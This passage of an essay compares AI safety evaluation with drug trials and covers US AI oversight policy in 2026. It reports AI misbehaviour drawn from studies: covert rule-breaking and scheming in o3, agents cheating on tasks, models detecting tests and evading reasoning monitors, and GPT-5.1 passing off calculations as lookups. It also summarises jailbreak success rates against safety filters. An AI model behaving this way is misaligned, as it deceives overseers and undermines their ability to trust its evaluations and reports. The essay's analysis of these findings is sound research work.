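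Most earlier research on AI persuasion had measured only open persuasion, in which someone sits down with a chatbot to be persuaded. In this experiment, open persuasion had ten times the effect of covert persuasion in everyday use. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. In a related test about social media, the effect fell from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations over three weeks. The result also concerns only one topic, and companies could try methods that the researchers did not.

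Velez and colleagues tested an instruction to persuade, but the same design could test a safeguard against persuasion. Half the users would get a chatbot with a filter that blocks covert arguments, and half would get the same chatbot without it. Their study took about 100 days from the first enrolment to the last survey, nearly as long as the estimated 110 days, mentioned earlier, between one major model and the next.

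### Models with and without a safety method

Researchers have run controlled comparisons of several named safety methods. The comparisons are often good, but nearly all the benefits were measured in tests.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used the design most like a trial of a training procedure. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on a full dataset and others on a version without text that could help someone make biological weapons, so the filtering was the main difference between the models. The filtered models had less knowledge of this subject but did as well in others. They were also resistant to being taught the missing knowledge, through up to 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens (fragments of text). But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt. Measuring knowledge in a small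 model also does not directly show whether fewer people manage to make a weapon, which is the outcome that matters.

Filters around a finished model are easier to evaluate, because researchers can compare results with the filters on and off. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained filters to block dangerous questions and answers, using examples generated from a written list of what is allowed. Anthropic tried 10,000 computer-generated "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and 86 per cent succeeded without the filters, compared with 4.4 per cent with them. When the company invited the public to attack a demonstration version in February 2025, four people got past all eight levels.

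The study also found that, in real traffic, the filters raised the share of harmless-looking requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points. The evidence for this side effect therefore came from actual users, while the evidence for the benefit came only from simulated attacks. This is less odd than measuring a drug's side effects in patients and its efficacy in a test tube, because few users are trying to make weapons and a company can't easily find out what they did afterwards.

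*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) reports the results most relevant to worries about deception. Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about written principles before it acts, in this case principles against deceiving people or secretly breaking rules. Researchers at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research compared versions of OpenAI's o3 model before and after this training, using 26 tests that differed greatly from the training examples. The share of runs with covert rule-breaking fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for a smaller model, o4-mini.

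A thirtyfold reduction would be remarkable in any drug trial, but the researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement would disappear in real use. The models often noted in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced the misconduct. The models are also several generations old, so the figures may not apply to current ones even if the method still works.

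Few studies have compared test results with what a model did after release. In OpenAI's work on *production evaluations* (December 2025), researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a newer model write another, so that the test looked like ordinary use. They could then compare the rate of misbehaviour in the test with the rate after release. They reported that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator and then presented the answer as though it had looked something up. The method is a promising way to check whether a test predicts common faults, but a sample of ordinary conversations is unlikely to include the rarest and worst ones.

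The steps developers take to keep a model safe also need testing. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still produce a misaligned model. An inspector could truthfully confirm that the developer of such a model had screened all its training data.

### Test scores as stand-ins for harm

Most of these studies used surrogate endpoints, like the heart rhythm recordings in CAST. This is partly unavoidable, but it leaves open whether a model with a better score does less harm.

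Gray Swan, a security company, launched a public tracker of its tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in early December 2026. It includes how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios:

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 per cent |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 per cent |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 per cent |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 per cent |
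| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 per cent |

These differences are large enough that a company choosing an agent would be sensible to consider them. But they are evidence about models rather than procedures. The models differ in size, age, data and training, so nobody can tell from the table which step made OpenAI's model cheat less. The scores of Google's two models differ almost eightfold, which suggests that a model's developer is a poor guide to its score.

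The scores also measure cheating in Gray Swan's scenarios, not losses to customers. An agent that often cheats in trivial ways might harm its users less than one that rarely cheats but hides a serious failure. Researchers could test how well the score predicts harm by following many models after release and checking whether those with high cheating rates cause more incidents per task. They would then have to test safety methods in the same way, because a method such as training a model on scenarios much like the test might lower its score but do little to reduce harm.

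### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a tablet, an AI model might behave differently when someone is watching, and the signs of this are growing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a safety report quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026, found that the model showed more signs of detecting that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

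This is the model with the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table. The low rate may be genuine, since OpenAI's tests differ from Gray Swan's and a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. But the score alone doesn't show whether the model rarely cheats in general or cheats less when it detects a test. A procedure that taught models to recognise tests could look like a safety improvement in every before-and-after comparison.

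Researchers can partly correct for a model's awareness of being tested. They can make tests resemble real work, as the production evaluations do, or alter the model's internal processing to suppress that awareness and see whether its behaviour gets worse. They can also search its written reasoning for mentions of a test, although a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Measuring behaviour after release avoids most of the problem because the model is then doing real work, but it exposes real people to any failures.

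### How many trials a rare harm needs

Suppose that a model fails badly once in every 1,000 uses. The chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is 0.999^*n*, which first drops below 5 per cent at 2,995 trials. A developer therefore needs about 3,000 trials with no failures to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one trial fails, the number rises to about 4,700. Rarer failures need proportionally more:

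| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | 1 |

Even if there are no failures in 3,000 trials, the true failure rate could still be nearly 1,000 per million uses. That rate may be tolerable if a failure means a badly formatted spreadsheet, but not if it means working instructions for a weapon.

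Showing that a procedure reduces a rare harm takes even more data than showing that the harm is rare. If a procedure halved the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, a randomised study would need about 47,000 uses in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. If the failure rate started at 1 in a million, the study would need about 47 million uses in each group to detect a halving.

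AI developers have an advantage over drug companies because simulated trials cost little and hurt nobody. Three million runs are feasible for short tasks. But the calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running the same 25 scenarios 120 times each gives 3,000 runs, but they provide far less evidence about a situation outside those scenarios than 3,000 independent trials would. Attackers also don't choose their prompts at random. Someone who finds a trick that works once can repeat it and share it, so a failure rate for ordinary users is a poor guide to deliberate misuse.

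Nobody could wait to count cases of the worst outcomes, such as permanent loss of control over an AI system. Evidence would have to come from less serious events that might lead to them, such as a model escaping the computer system meant to contain it. Those events are surrogates too, and researchers may never be able to check them fully against the outcomes they stand for.

### Proposals for drug-style approval

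Some people think governments should require evidence before a model goes on sale, as they do for drugs. The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an agency to do this in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). More recently, Michael Posner of New York University's Stern business school proposed mandatory review of the most advanced models. The attraction is that a developer would have to produce the evidence or lose sales, whereas now it can release a model and leave others to find the faults.

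Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined FDA-style approval regulation for AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) and found several ways in which it fits badly. Regulators would struggle to define the product, since other companies adapt a model and build it into their own services. They would also face harms whose probability nobody can estimate, and harms that spread beyond the person using the product. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a licence that depends on experiments, so it needs reliable experiments.

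Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), by a colleague of Posner's, accepts much of this. A drug has a known formula, but a model's behaviour depends on later training, how people use it and what other systems it connects to. The article argues that hacking is an exception, because a model either exploits a software weakness or it doesn't. Testers can therefore measure hacking more objectively than whether a model would help make a biological weapon or encourage self-harm. For this reason, the article favours a compulsory review that starts with hacking.

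Hacking is a good place to start because it can be tested objectively, but the tests still measure only ability. A model that can break into a computer may be harmless if its developer gives it only to people who repair software, and a weaker one may do great damage if criminals can run it freely. A low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that can't find any weaknesses is unlikely to cause much harm by hacking, at least until someone improves it.

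Other critics worry more about power than about evidence. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a regulatory "choke point" will become a political tool for whoever is in office. It would rather developers shared important new models with government testers a few weeks before release, which needs no new law. In the United States, a licensing scheme might also conflict with the right to free speech if courts treated a model's outputs as protected, and the government would then need clear standards, quick decisions and an appeals process. Drug approval has these features too. Without them, a company refused permission could hardly tell whether the reason was inadequate evidence or its politics.

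### What the United States did in 2026

In the spring of 2026 the American government briefly seemed to favour approving AI models the way it approves drugs. Anthropic had revealed that its Mythos model could quickly find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software, some of them decades old. In May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said in a television interview that the White House was considering an order under which future models would be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

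The government's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had carried out 40 evaluations and had agreements with five companies, but had only about 30 staff, according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*.

President Trump cancelled one version of the order in May and signed a weaker one on 2 June. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, companies could volunteer a model for government testing up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. National security agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered". The order stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A month later, Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing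 White House adviser on AI, told the Financial Times that "There will not be an FDA for AI", as quoted in PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released the model widely only after officials agreed in July. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing without a law, published standards or a right of appeal. The Foundation for American Innovation, which is on the other side of American politics, reached much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

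The description seems fair for those months. A company that has seen the government withdraw a competitor's model will not treat the next request as optional. But a licence to sell a drug comes after a published finding about the evidence, and no comparable finding accompanied these decisions.

The White House finished the testing framework in early August but did not publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the tests and the thresholds for covered models were classified, while the framework was withheld but not classified. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, according to Fortune (2026). Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported one exemption, for cheaper models that anyone can download, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. The framework was still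 not public in mid-October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered and who had seen it.

There are good reasons to keep some test questions secret, since publishing them could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But keeping the whole framework secret prevents outsiders from checking whether a pass predicts anything. When the FDA reconsidered phenylephrine, outside researchers could read the old studies and show what was wrong with them.

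### Whether the American tests measure outcomes

From what is known, the framework seems to test models' abilities. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, describes it as a way to test how well models can hack. The testing centre, now called CAISSI, has a wider remit. NIST, in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, says the centre will evaluate "capabilities that may pose risks to national security", with a focus on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. It will also look for weaknesses and hidden behaviour in the systems of America's adversaries. None of this requires a developer to show that a safety procedure reduces harm.

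These tests resemble the early phase of a drug trial, which looks for toxic doses. They can reveal a danger before release, but the persuasion experiment shows that a model's measured ability can differ greatly from its effect in ordinary use. Tests could also underestimate that effect if people find uses for a model that testers did not imagine.

People will also trust the tests less if they doubt the testers' independence. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. This gives a foreign government, or a company that fails a test, a reason to suspect that someone changed a result, though it doesn't show that anyone did.

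On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It is voluntary and covers the companies' internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December officials and company leaders set deadlines for four of its goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). The deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

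The companies will therefore have auditors before the deadline for the standards. This could be useful if the auditors help to write demanding standards. If they mainly confirm that each company follows its own controls, evidence that those controls work will have to come from outside the accord.

The government's AI task force is one possible source of outcome evidence. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported in October that the task force had told developers to report incidents, including models acting outside their instructions. A count of these incidents alone could mislead, because a company that monitors its models closely will find more to report. Researchers would also need to know how many tasks each model had carried out, which safeguards were on at the time, and how closely the company had monitored it. Driverless car companies already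 report crashes under a common federal definition, and researchers can divide those by miles driven. Calculating a similar rate for AI agents would first require choosing a unit to use instead of miles.
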